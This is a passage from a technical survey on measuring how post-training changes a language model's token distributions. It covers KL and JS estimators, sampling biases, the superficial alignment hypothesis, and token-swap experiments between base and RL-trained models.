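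The gap can be large in long responses. If ordinary JS is 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 positions, the sum is 10 nats, but the JS between two response distributions can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Once the prefix makes it almost certain which model wrote the response, $w_t$ is close to 0 or 1 and further tokens add little information, however much the two next-token distributions differ. A plain average of per-token JS is a fair description of how much the models differ at the prefixes in a given text, but it isn't the JS between their responses, even when multiplied by the length.

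Equal-weight values do give an upper bound on the joint JS. For a pair of variables, *Beyond H-Divergence* (2020) bounds the joint JS by the sum of the first variable's JS and two expectations, one under each distribution, of the second variable's JS given the first. In the example, the bound is 0.193 + 0.2 × 0.102 + 0.8 × 0.102 ≈ 0.295 nats. Over many positions, the bound soon exceeds ln 2, the maximum possible JS, and is then no longer informative.

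*f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses such formulas to train small models to imitate large ones. It proves that both directions of KL, as well as JS, split exactly into terms for single steps, while for total variation the sum of such terms is only an upper bound. In the example, the total variation between the responses is 0.62 and the bound is 0.80. The JS formula uses text from both models and compares each model with the average $m$. The equality holds only if $m$ is the mixture of whole responses, so code that averages the two next-token distributions at every prefix does not compute the JS between responses.

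### Estimating the KL divergence from samples

Evaluators cannot list every possible response to compute the KL divergence exactly, so they have to estimate it from a sample. Amini and colleagues compare several ways to do this.

**Plain Monte Carlo** averages the log ratio over $M$ responses sampled from the tuned model. The log ratio is a response's log probability under the tuned model minus its log probability under the base model. This estimator is unbiased, so its expected value is the true KL divergence, and its variance is the variance of the log ratio divided by $M$. A single log ratio can be far from the true KL divergence and can even be negative, although the KL divergence itself is never negative. In the example, the response "What is" has probability 0.10 under the tuned model and 0.72 under the base model, so its log ratio is −1.97.

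**Schulman's control variate.** A control variate is a quantity with a known average. Adding it, minus that average, leaves the expected value of an estimate unchanged and may cancel some of the noise. John Schulman proposed $q(y)/p(y) - 1$ in 2020. Its average over the tuned model's responses is zero, because $\sum_y p(y)\,q(y)/p(y) = \sum_y q(y) = 1$, provided that the tuned model can produce everything the base model can. With $r = q(y)/p(y)$, the value for each response becomes

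$$-\ln r + r - 1,$$

which is never negative because $\ln r \le r - 1$.

Non-negative values do not guarantee lower variance. If a response is rare under the tuned model but much more likely under the base model, $r$ is very large, and so is the estimate whenever that response is sampled. Schulman's version fixes the control variate's coefficient at 1 for convenience. Amini and colleagues derive the coefficient that gives the lowest variance, which depends on the two models.

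**The Rao-Blackwellized estimator.** This version also samples responses from the tuned model, but it uses them only as prefixes. At each position, it computes the exact KL divergence over the entire vocabulary, and it adds these values along the response:

$$\hat{D}_{\mathrm{RB}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid y^{(i)}_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid y^{(i)}_{<t})\big).$$

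By the chain rule, the expected value is again the true KL divergence. The estimate is never negative, because no term in the sum is. The name comes from a statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given some known information, here the prefix. The token drawn at a position therefore affects the estimate only through the later prefixes that contain it.

The next table shows what each method would give for a single sampled response in the example. The mean and standard deviation use the tuned model's probabilities.

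| Sampled response | Tuned probability | Base probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Schulman's version | Rao-Blackwellized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| "What is" | 0.10 | 0.72 | −1.97 | 4.23 | 1.34 |
| "What about" | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 1.34 |
| Mean | | | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Standard deviation | | | 1.03 | 1.11 | 0.20 |

Schulman's version is slightly noisier than plain Monte Carlo here. With the best coefficient, about 0.48, its standard deviation would be 0.27.

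Amini and colleagues present a proof that the Rao-Blackwellized estimator never has a higher variance than plain Monte Carlo. This holds at any single position but can fail for the sum over positions. Suppose the tuned model writes "Yes" or "Sure thing" with probability 0.5 each. The base model starts with "Yes" with probability 0.25 and with "Sure" with probability 0.75, and after "Sure" it writes "thing" a third of the time. Both responses have probability 0.25 under the base model, so plain Monte Carlo gives the exact answer, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, every time. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator gives 0.14 for "Yes" and 1.24 for "Sure thing". Its average is correct, but plain Monte Carlo has no noise because the log ratios at the two positions of "Sure thing" offset each other. Such cancellation is probably rare in real models, but because it is possible, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator's advantage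 on whole responses has to be checked empirically.

The experiment by Amini and colleagues supports the estimator in practice. Their reference model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDB movie reviews, which they trained further with DPO to write positive reviews. For each training prompt, they sampled four responses, formed all six pairs, and used a sentiment classifier to label the more positive response in each pair as preferred. To measure the shift, they took the first two to eight tokens of 512 other reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 responses to each from the DPO-trained model. The table gives the average KL estimate over the prompts, plus or minus its standard deviation, for three sample sizes.

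| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's version | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate with the best coefficient | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

With one response per prompt, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator has a little under half the variance of plain Monte Carlo, so it is about as precise as plain Monte Carlo with two. Schulman's version did much worse. Some of the tuned model's rare responses were negative reviews to which the reference model assigned fairly high probability, which made $r$ extremely large. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing this ratio. It may also be low because much of the true average comes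 from responses too rare to appear even among 4,000 samples.

They also trained 36 models with different strengths of KL penalty, 18 using the plain Monte Carlo estimate of KL and 18 using the Rao-Blackwellized estimate. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% came from the Rao-Blackwellized group. The experiment covered one small model and one task, but it suggests that noise in the KL estimate can affect training as well as measurement.

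The Rao-Blackwellized estimator adds little computation, because a model already computes a score for every vocabulary token at each step. The main obstacle is getting access to both models' full next-token distributions, which the estimator needs, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

### The offset from top-p sampling

All these estimators assume that responses are sampled from one model's full distribution. Many studies generate text with top-p sampling but score it with the untruncated probabilities, which biases the estimates.

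Suppose the base model writes the text, as in Sheikh's measurement. At a given prefix, the sampler keeps a set $S$ of tokens with total probability $Z$ and draws token $i$ from it with probability $\tilde q_i = q_i / Z$. The average log ratio of the drawn tokens, scored with the untruncated probabilities, is

$$\sum_{i \in S} \tilde q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i} = \sum_{i \in S} \tilde q_i \ln \frac{\tilde q_i Z}{p_i} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde q \,\|\, p) + \ln Z.$$

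The retained mass $Z$ is at most 1, so $\ln Z$ is zero or negative, and the estimate is lower than the KL divergence of the truncated base distribution from the tuned model by $-\ln Z$. With $p = 0.95$, the sampler retains at least 95% of the probability, so the difference is at most $-\ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051$ nats per token.

The estimate can therefore be negative even with unlimited samples. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and the sampler keeps only the first. If training raises the first token's probability to nearly 1, the log ratio is about ln(0.95/1) ≈ −0.051 for every sample.

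Sheikh encountered this on an arithmetic task, where the base model's solutions came from top-p sampling at 0.95. He puts the offset between 0.0033 and 0.051 nats per token. He scored all the checkpoints on the same texts, so they share a single offset somewhere in this range, and it doesn't change their order or the gaps between them. The offset explains why one lightly changed checkpoint had a negative value, −0.0034. The most heavily changed checkpoints had values of about 0.10 to 0.15, so an offset near the top of the range would be substantial even for them. Over 1,000 tokens, the offset would total between 3.3 and 51 nats.

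An evaluator who records $Z$ at each position can add $-\ln Z$ back. This recovers the KL divergence of the truncated distribution, not the full one, because the text still contains none of the tokens the sampler excluded. It is simpler to generate the text for a KL estimate without truncation and at a temperature of 1.

### Sums, means and percentiles

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, with a KL divergence of 0.001 nats at 980 positions and 1 nat at the other 20. The sum is 0.98 + 20 ≈ 21 nats, and the mean is 0.021 nats per token. The change in the model looks very small if we use the mean but drastic if we use the sum, because an average log ratio of 21 nats between whole responses corresponds to a probability ratio of about 1.3 billion.

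Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The sum, averaged over responses from the first model, is the KL divergence between the response distributions. The mean describes an average position in the text. Neither shows that 2% of the positions account for 95% of the total, because a response of the same length with 0.021 nats at every position would have the same sum and mean.

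Response length distorts both the sum and the mean. If two checkpoints differ from the base model equally at every position but one writes responses twice as long, its sum is twice as large. This matters because post-training often changes response length. The mean, by contrast, falls as responses get longer if the changes occur mainly in one part of the text. Suppose the first 10 positions each contribute 1 nat and all later ones contribute 0.001. The mean is 0.101 in a 100-token response and 0.011 in a 1,000-token response, although the opening is the same in both. The sums, 10.09 and 10.99, are much closer.

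In Sheikh's results, the mean depends on the cutoff. For one heavily changed checkpoint on the arithmetic task, the mean was 0.161 nats over the first 1,024 tokens of each text but 0.139 over the full texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Across all checkpoints with positive values, the full-text mean was 8.2% to 27% lower than the 1,024-token mean. The difference from the base also varied with position in the text. For the same checkpoint, it was 0.014 nats at positions 8 to 15, where the text mostly restated the problem, 0.207 at positions 128 to 255, and 0.150 at positions 512 to 1,024.

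Even "mean KL per token" is ambiguous when responses differ in length. Suppose one response has 10 tokens, another has 990, and the per-token KL sums to 5 nats in each. Pooling all the tokens, which gives long responses more weight, yields 10/1,000 = 0.01 nats per token. Averaging the two responses' means, which gives each response the same weight, yields about 0.25.

One remedy is to use the same number of initial positions for every checkpoint and count positions after the end of a response as zero. By the chain rule, the expected sum then equals the KL divergence between the models' distributions over that many initial tokens. This sum excludes later positions, so studies should state any cutoff they use.

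Percentiles can distinguish responses whose sums and means are about the same. In the 1,000-token example, the median and the 95th percentile are both 0.001 nats, while the 99th percentile is 1 nat. In the evenly changed response, all three are 0.021 nats. But percentiles also depend on length. If the response continued for another 3,000 tokens at 0.001 nats each, the 20 large values would make up only 0.5% of the positions, and the 99th percentile would fall to 0.001 nats. It therefore helps to compute percentiles within fixed ranges of positions.

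The percentiles should use exact KL values over the vocabulary, not the log ratios of the sampled tokens. Percentiles keep the randomness in individual log ratios that averaging would remove. In the "Paris" example, drawing "What" first gives a log ratio of −1.39 at a position where the KL divergence is 0.83.

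## Scoring both models on the same text

Teacher forcing gives two models the same prefix at every position, so any difference between their next-token distributions comes from their weights. The result still depends on who wrote the text. The best-known study of this kind, by Lin and colleagues, used only text from post-trained models, which is one reason its conclusion is open to dispute.

### The procedure

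To compare a base model with a post-trained one, an evaluator takes these steps:

1. Choose the prompts and at least one response to each, and convert everything to token IDs once. If a model wrote the responses, keep the IDs it generated. Turning them into text and encoding the text again may split a word differently, which changes the prefix.
2. Run each model over the same sequence of IDs. Current language models can compute the next-token distributions for every position of a given text in a single pass, so scoring a response is much faster than generating it.
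3. Line up the outputs. The distribution for the first response token is the model's output at the last prompt token, and the same offset of one applies at every later position, including the end token.
4. At each response position, compute a measure such as JS, KL or base rank, and store it with the position.

Scoring a model against itself should give zero divergence everywhere, which is a quick way to find mistakes in the code.

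The chat template complicates the second step. Its special tokens may have been rare or absent in the base model's training data, and this may account for part of the measured difference. The evaluator can instead give the base model a plain-text version of the prompt, but then the two models have different prefixes. Either choice is defensible if the study reports it.

The procedure holds the prompt, the earlier response tokens and the response length constant. It does not measure how often either model would have written that response, or what it would have written instead. A base model might make the same predictions as an assistant at every position after the fifth and still almost never produce such an answer, because its own responses diverge at the first token.

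### Who writes the text

Text written by the post-trained model shows, token by token, how the base model would have to change to reproduce the assistant's answers. *Sparse but Critical* uses responses written by the RL-trained model for this. Text from the tuned model is also right for estimating KL(tuned‖base), because the chain rule weights each prefix by how often the tuned model writes it.

Scoring both models on text from the base model shows how far training moved the model away from its original behavior, such as following a question with more questions. Sheikh's measurements, for example, use the base model's arithmetic solutions.

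Text from a third party lets an evaluator score many checkpoints on one set of responses. *Sparse but Critical* took a similar approach to a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scoring the intermediate checkpoints on responses from the final one. JS divergence from the base model grew throughout training, and the 95th and 99th percentiles grew faster than the lower ones. Changing responses can't explain this growth, since the text was the same each time. But the text came from the end of the run, so the results mostly show progress towards the final model and may miss changes that mattered only in the responses of earlier checkpoints.

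Scoring both models on human writing is useful for finding out whether post-training made a model worse at predicting ordinary text, such as news articles. It is less informative about conversations, since neither model may ever write like a journalist when answering a user's question.

Text from any of these sources may contain prefixes that one of the models would almost never write. Suppose a base model begins its response with "Thank you for asking!" once in 100,000 attempts. How it continues from there affects only one in 100,000 of its own responses, so someone sampling from it would hardly notice whether it continued well or badly. But if the assistant starts this way half the time, the prefix has a large weight in an average over assistant-written text. The same problem occurs when the evaluator scores an assistant on text written by a base model. Improbable prefixes still matter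 if a user supplies them, for example by writing the start of the model's response.

The choice of text can also distort comparisons between training methods. *The Imitation Game* (2026) sorts positions on reasoning and mathematics problems by base rank. After SFT, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, while GRPO changed the model less. *Sparse but Critical* also found more high-divergence positions after SFT than after DAPO. In both studies, each tuned model wrote its own text. RL trains a model on its own samples, whereas the SFT model in *Sparse but Critical* learned from 42,000 examples distilled from another model, DeepSeek-R1. The SFT model's responses were therefore probably less like the base model's own writing, and the Qwen team acknowledges that the base model may be more uncertain on such text. Scoring the base model and both tuned models on the same responses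 would show how much of the gap between SFT and RL remains.

The choice of prompts also affects the result. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on preference pairs about the accuracy of biographies and compared it with the same chat model before this training. Tokens whose rank had changed were almost three times as frequent in new biographies as in answers to open-ended questions on other subjects. The researchers counted any change of rank, a looser criterion than a base rank above 3, but they used it for both sets of prompts.

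Difficulty has a smaller effect in *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026), which scores a reference model's solutions under a base model at five levels of difficulty. The share of positions where the two models had the same top token fell from 93.11% to 90.79% as the problems became harder, which means disagreements became about a third more frequent.

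### The token-shift study

In 2023, Lin and colleagues set out to test the "superficial alignment hypothesis" proposed by the LIMA team, which had obtained a good assistant by fine-tuning a 65B base model on only 1,000 examples. According to the hypothesis, a base model already has the knowledge it needs, and alignment tuning (SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback) mainly teaches it which format to use with users. The evidence for this was indirect, so Lin and colleagues wanted to see directly which tokens the tuning had changed.

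Their main example was Llama-2-7b and its chat version. The chat model used greedy decoding to answer 1,000 prompts, 800 of them ordinary requests and 200 of them attempts to obtain harmful content. The researchers then found the base rank of every token in the answers.

On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. In one answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were all at unshifted positions. The researchers also compared Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, two pairs in which the tuned model had gone through SFT only. Across the three pairs, 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted. (The 92.2% figure leaves 7.8%, slightly above that range.)

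The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. They included "However", "Here" and "To", and polite openings such as "Thank" and "Hello". They also included "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", which introduced closing reminders. Words used in refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry", were also common.

The models differed less as the response went on. The average KL divergence fell, and the average probability that the base model assigned to the chat model's token rose to nearly 1 towards the end. The average rank of the chat model's token under the base model was below 5 soon after the fifth token. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment tuning is superficial, in that it mainly teaches the language style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from the base model.

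### Is alignment tuning superficial?

The percentages can make the change seem smaller than it is. Llama-2-7b-chat's answers to these prompts averaged 247 words. The two models agreed at 77.7% of positions, so even at one token per word, the base model, decoding greedily, would have chosen a different token at about 55 positions in an average answer. At about 19 of those positions, the chat model's token was outside the base model's top three.

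Some of the agreement also has nothing to do with alignment. Almost any language model will predict the rest of a long word from its first piece, and the same is true of much grammar and punctuation. Two base models trained separately with the same tokenizer would therefore agree at many positions. Their rate of agreement on the same text would be a useful baseline for the 77.7%.

Style and substance are also harder to separate than the word lists suggest. "Cannot" is a common word with little content, but it can determine whether a model refuses a dangerous request. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 and ChatGPT grade responses from 1 to 5 on six aspects. With only a simple template around the prompt, the Llama-2-7b base model scored 1.57 for safety, while the chat model scored 5.00. The base model was also worse on factual accuracy, at 3.14 against 4.26, and averaged 2.90 against 4.47 over all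 six aspects. So two models can agree on most tokens of one model's answers and still give answers of very different quality when each writes its own.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from the study's second half, where Lin and colleagues changed the base model's prompt but not its weights. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three worked examples in an assistant's style before the question, totalling 1,011 tokens. This raised the Llama-2-7b base model's average score from 2.90 to 4.33, and using eight examples brought its safety score to 4.97. Mistral-7b with URIAL scored 4.63, higher than Mistral-Instruct's 4.44. Llama-2-70b with URIAL scored 4.74, also slightly higher than its chat version's 4.67.

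These results suggest that alignment tuning did not supply most of the knowledge behind the chat models' answers. They also support the claim that a base model, given a suitable context, can do much of what an assistant does. They do not show that tuning changes little, because the same base models did much worse without that context. Lin and colleagues write that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

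### Why the divergence falls along the response

One explanation for the falling curve is that alignment tuning mainly changed early decisions, such as how to open a response and whether to refuse. Later tokens depend more on grammar and knowledge, which tuning did not change. If so, the small divergence late in a response means the two models really are similar there.

The other explanation is that the base model adapts to the text it receives. After 50 tokens of a polite, well-organized answer, the most probable continuation is in the same style, even for a model that would never have started that way. Scoring both models on the same text then hides part of the difference between them.

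A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are only two tokens, one typical of assistants and one typical of web pages. A model writes the assistant token with probability 0.75 at each position when it is writing like an assistant, and 0.25 when it is writing like a web page. The base model writes 5% of its responses like an assistant and 95% like a web page. The tuned model differs only in that it always writes like an assistant.

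By Bayes' rule, each assistant token in the prefix triples the odds that the response is in the assistant's manner, and each web token divides them by three. The table shows the base model's probability for the assistant token and KL(tuned‖base) in nats, first for prefixes of only assistant tokens and then for prefixes of only web tokens. The tuned model's probability for the assistant token is always 0.75.

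| Response tokens so far | Base probability after assistant tokens | KL after assistant tokens | Base probability after web tokens | KL after web tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The divergence almost disappears within six tokens on assistant text, although the base model writes like an assistant in only one of twenty responses. It never falls on web text. The example is extreme because its tuned model ignores the prefix. A real assistant would adapt somewhat to web text, so the divergence in the last column would probably fall too.

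Both explanations have some evidence behind them. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also reports that disagreement between an instruction-tuned model and its base falls over the course of the response and then stays low, which it attributes to the longer context making up for the difference. Lin and colleagues note that the base model can fluently produce the answer once it is given the prefix "Thank you for asking! The". URIAL shows the same sensitivity to context on a larger scale, so it supports the second explanation of the curve as well as the claim that the base model already had the knowledge.

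*Sparse but Critical* found, however, that divergence does not simply fall as the context grows. After RLVR, the average JS was highest near the beginning of the response, fell through the middle and rose modestly at the end, where the model formats its final answer and stops. If context alone drove the curve, JS would be lowest at the end, where the context is longest. Individual responses also had high values scattered throughout. After SFT, JS was elevated along the whole response, though it was still higher near the start. In these models, at least, some differences persist even when the two models share a lot of text.

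A third possible cause is that text becomes more predictable as it goes on. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens, over every five tokens of output. The base models' branching factor was often two to five times that of the aligned models, but it usually fell over the course of the response in both. Replacing the model's own earlier tokens with random ones made the branching factor jump, and it fell again once the model continued from its own text. This narrowing therefore does not depend on alignment tuning. It can reduce the measured divergence without the base model becoming any more like an assistant, because two models that both give the same token a probability of 0.99 can differ only in how they distribute the remaining 0.01.

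How a study averages over positions can also change the shape of the curve. If it averages by token number, the value at position 400 comes only from responses at least 400 tokens long, which may answer different kinds of prompts than shorter responses do. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) instead divides each response into 100 equal parts before averaging, because its reasoning responses vary in length. This keeps every response in every part of the curve, but it averages the tenth token of a short answer with the hundredth token of an answer ten times as long.

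### Disagreement and the base model's uncertainty

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, tested whether a base model's probabilities can predict where its aligned version will differ from it. They compared Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b with their aligned versions, using 200 prompts each from a mathematics set, a general knowledge test and the prompts that Lin and colleagues had assembled. As in the earlier study, the aligned model generated the text and the base model scored it.

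The two models disagreed more often where the base model was less certain. For Llama-2-70b on the mathematics problems, when the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1, the aligned model had a different top token more than 90% of the time. The 11% of positions where the base model's top probability was below 0.5 included over 80% of the positions where the aligned model's token was outside the base model's top three.

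Part of this pattern is expected, because a smaller change can reorder tokens when the model is uncertain. If the two leading tokens have probabilities 0.08 and 0.07, the second overtakes the first once their ratio changes by a little over 14%. If they have probabilities 0.95 and 0.02, the ratio has to change by a factor of nearly 50. A study that counts changes in the top token will therefore find more of them at uncertain positions, even if training changed the log probabilities by similar amounts everywhere.

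The positions with large changes were also fairly similar across models of different sizes, at least for Llama-2. At these positions, the token that Llama-2-70b-chat ranked first was in Llama-2-7b-chat's top three 65% to 83% of the time, depending on the task. This fits the idea that tuning teaches a general manner that doesn't require a large model's knowledge. The evidence from OLMo is weaker, at 38% to 47%. Fei and colleagues also had small aligned models supply tokens wherever a large base model was uncertain, which raised the Llama-2 and OLMo base models' average scores to the level of their aligned versions.

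*Sparse but Critical* compared two RLVR methods and found that SimpleRL changed mostly positions where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO also changed many where it was confident. Some of this difference comes from the setting that limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. When the Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two versions of this limit, the looser one led to a greater share of changes at confident positions. Even under DAPO, only about 5% of the new top tokens at high-divergence positions had a base probability below 0.01.

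If the base model becomes more certain over the course of a response, that alone will tend to make the divergence curve fall. An evaluator can check this by comparing early and late positions where the base model's top token has about the same probability. If divergence is still lower at the late positions, growing certainty can't be the whole explanation.

### Scoring text from both models

Lin et al. and Fei et al. scored only text that the aligned model wrote. An evaluator could isolate the effect of the text by collecting both models' responses to the same prompts and computing the same measure on each set. JS is convenient for this because it is symmetric. An evaluator who has the full distributions can also compute KL in both directions on both sets with little extra computation.

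If the divergence stayed high along the base model's text but fell along the assistant's, that would be good evidence that measuring on the assistant's text alone understates the difference. A low divergence on both would be harder to interpret, because the two models might really be similar or each might be adapting to the other's text.

The two sets would probably give different results for the end token. An assistant's answer to "What is the capital of France?" contains a single point where the model stops, and a base model may also assign the end token a high probability there. If the base model's own response continues with questions about Germany and Italy, it passes several points where the assistant would probably have stopped, and those points appear only in the base model's text.

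## Free generation and path dependence

Under free generation, path dependence can account for the whole measured difference between two models at a position. Suppose a response has only two tokens. The first is A or B, and the base model writes A with probability 0.9 and the tuned model with probability 0.1. The second is X or Y, and both models write X with probability 0.95 after A and 0.05 after B.

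X is then the second token in 86% of the base model's responses (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), but in 14% of the tuned model's.

| Event | Base probability | Tuned probability | JS (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token is A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Second token is X, over all responses | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Second token is X, after A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Second token is X, after B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

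Training changed only the first token. Because of path dependence, the second tokens in the two sets of responses also differ, with a JS divergence of 0.29 nats, about 42% of the maximum. Someone who counts second tokens may wrongly conclude that training changed how the model chooses between X and Y.

Adding the JS values for the two positions gives 0.66 nats, which counts the same difference twice. By the chain rule, the JS between the whole responses is 0.37 nats, because the second position adds nothing given the first token.

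Free generation can also hide a change. Suppose both models start with A half the time. The base model still writes X with probability 0.95 after A and 0.05 after B, but in the tuned model these two probabilities are swapped. Both models write X as the second token in half of their responses, so the second-token counts match even though the JS divergence between the models is 0.49 nats at either prefix.

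In this small example, an evaluator could solve both problems by sorting the responses by their first token. This rarely works with real responses, because two sampled responses seldom share more than a short prefix. Teacher forcing gives both models the same text, so the evaluator can compare their predictions after identical prefixes.

### Splitting a difference into positions

There is an exact formula for how changes at single positions add up to a difference in outcomes. Let $f(y)$ be any score for a whole response, such as its length, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As before, $p$ is the tuned model and $q$ is the base model. Let $Q_q(y_{<t}, v)$ be the average score when a response starts with the prefix $y_{<t}$, continues with token $v$, and the base model writes the rest. Then

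$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[f(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[f(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim p} \sum_v \big(p(v \mid y_{<t}) - q(v \mid y_{<t})\big)\, Q_q(y_{<t}, v).$$

The difference in parentheses is the local change in a token's probability. $Q_q$ weights that change by what tends to follow the token. The general result is known in reinforcement learning as the performance-difference lemma and comes from Sham Kakade and John Langford.

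We can see why the formula holds by letting the tuned model write the first $t$ tokens of a response and the base model finish it. The base model writes everything when $t = 0$, and the tuned model does when $t$ equals the maximum length. Increasing $t$ by one changes only which model writes one token, and the formula adds up the effects of these changes.

In the two-token example, let the score be 1 if the second token is X and 0 otherwise. The tuned model's probability is 0.8 lower for A and 0.8 higher for B, so the first position contributes −0.8 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = −0.72. The second position contributes zero because both models assign the same probabilities to the second token given the first. The first position therefore accounts for the whole drop in expected score from 0.86 to 0.14.

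The changes in probability at a prefix add up to zero, so only differences between the $Q_q$ values matter. If training moves most of the probability from "big" to "large" and the rest of the response would be equally good after either word, the contribution is zero, however large the divergence. But moving just 0.02 of probability from a token that leads to a correct answer 10% of the time to one that does so 60% of the time raises accuracy from that prefix by one percentage point.

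### Local and total effects

The local effect of a training stage is its change to the next-token distributions at given prefixes. The total effect is the change in what the model writes on its own, including the effects of earlier tokens on later ones, and it can have the opposite sign from the local effect.

Suppose training also raises the probability of X at the second position from 0.05 to 0.25 after B, and leaves it at 0.95 after A. X still falls from 86% of responses to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32%, because the tuned model writes A only 10% of the time.

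The formula splits this drop of 0.54 into −0.72 from the first position and +0.18 from the second, with the base model finishing what the tuned model started. If the tuned model instead finishes what the base model started, the first position contributes −0.56 and the second +0.02. The change after B adds little in the second split because the base model writes B only 10% of the time. Both splits are correct, so a statement such as "the second position accounts for 0.18 of the change" is incomplete without specifying which model wrote the prefixes and which finished the responses.

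For DPO, for example, $q$ is the SFT checkpoint and $p$ is the DPO checkpoint. Scoring both on the same text measures the local effect of DPO at those prefixes, while having each generate its own responses to the prompts measures the total effect.

Connecting the two through the formula takes a lot of compute because it requires estimating $Q_q$ by sampling continuations. For one response of 1,000 tokens, trying two candidate tokens at every position with 32 continuations each would take 64,000 continuations. It takes less compute to swap tokens only where the models disagree and see how the outcome changes.

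### Swapping tokens between a base model and its RL-trained version

*Sparse but Critical* reports such an experiment with Qwen2.5-32B and two RL-trained versions of it, one from SimpleRL and one from DAPO. One model, called the primary, writes by default. The other model supplies the next token wherever the JS divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, given the text so far, exceeds a fixed threshold. The primary then continues from the altered text.

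The team ran this in both directions, inserting RL tokens into the base model's responses and base tokens into the RL model's. It also limited the number of swaps per response. Once a response reached the limit, the primary model wrote the rest alone. The team raised the limit step by step to see how accuracy changed with the number of swaps.

The table gives the number of swaps needed to bring one model roughly to the other's accuracy on two years of AIME problems. The counts exclude swaps that left the token unchanged. Responses could be up to 8,000 tokens.

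| Problems | RL recipe | Inserted tokens | Swaps per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RL into base | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | base into RL | 29 | 5% | 25.52% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RL into base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | base into RL | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
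| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RL into base | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | base into RL | 31 | 4.73% | 12.71% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RL into base | 230 | 6.47% | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | base into RL | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | below 4.5% |

With SimpleRL on AIME 2024, inserting about 38 tokens from the RL model into the base model's output tripled the base model's accuracy. Inserting about 29 tokens from the base model into the RL model's output removed the RL model's entire gain, even though the RL model still wrote about 95% of the text.

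Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps rose, and the first few swaps already had a measurable effect. This fits with many separate choices each contributing a little. However, the limit on swaps always allows the earliest ones, so raising it adds swaps at later positions, and the curves can't separate the effect of the number of swaps from the effect of their position.

Unsurprisingly, enough RL tokens give the base model the RL model's accuracy, but nobody could have known in advance how few swaps it would take. If the RL model writes the token wherever the two models disagree substantially, the result has to resemble the RL model's own writing. The team proves a version of this for a rule that uses KL instead of JS. Under that rule, the KL divergence of the mixed responses from the RL model's responses is at most the threshold times the average number of positions without a swap.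 With a threshold of 0.001 nats and 950 such positions, the bound is 0.95 nats. For JS, the team's proof needs weights that depend on the prefix, so it doesn't cover the ordinary JS used in the experiment.

The figure of 38 tokens also understates how much the RL model helped, because the software consulted the RL model at every position to decide where to swap. The base model could not have found these positions alone. The experiment shows that the RL model's advantage depends on its choices at a small share of positions, but not that teaching the base model 38 tokens would produce the same advantage.

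In terms of the formula, a swap has a large effect if the inserted token leads to much better or worse continuations than the token it replaced. The result depends on all the text generated after the swaps, so the experiment measures the total effects of local changes. On AIME 2025, the mixtures sometimes did slightly better or worse than either model alone. Inserting tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's score above 14%, while the RL model alone scored 12.71%. The Qwen team suggests that the mixture may avoid some of the RL model's failures, but the gap is small.

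### How long one token can matter

A token may influence later text indirectly. Starting with "Okay" might lead to a casual first sentence, which then leads to a long explanation. If so, "Okay" itself would stop mattering once the first sentence is written. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

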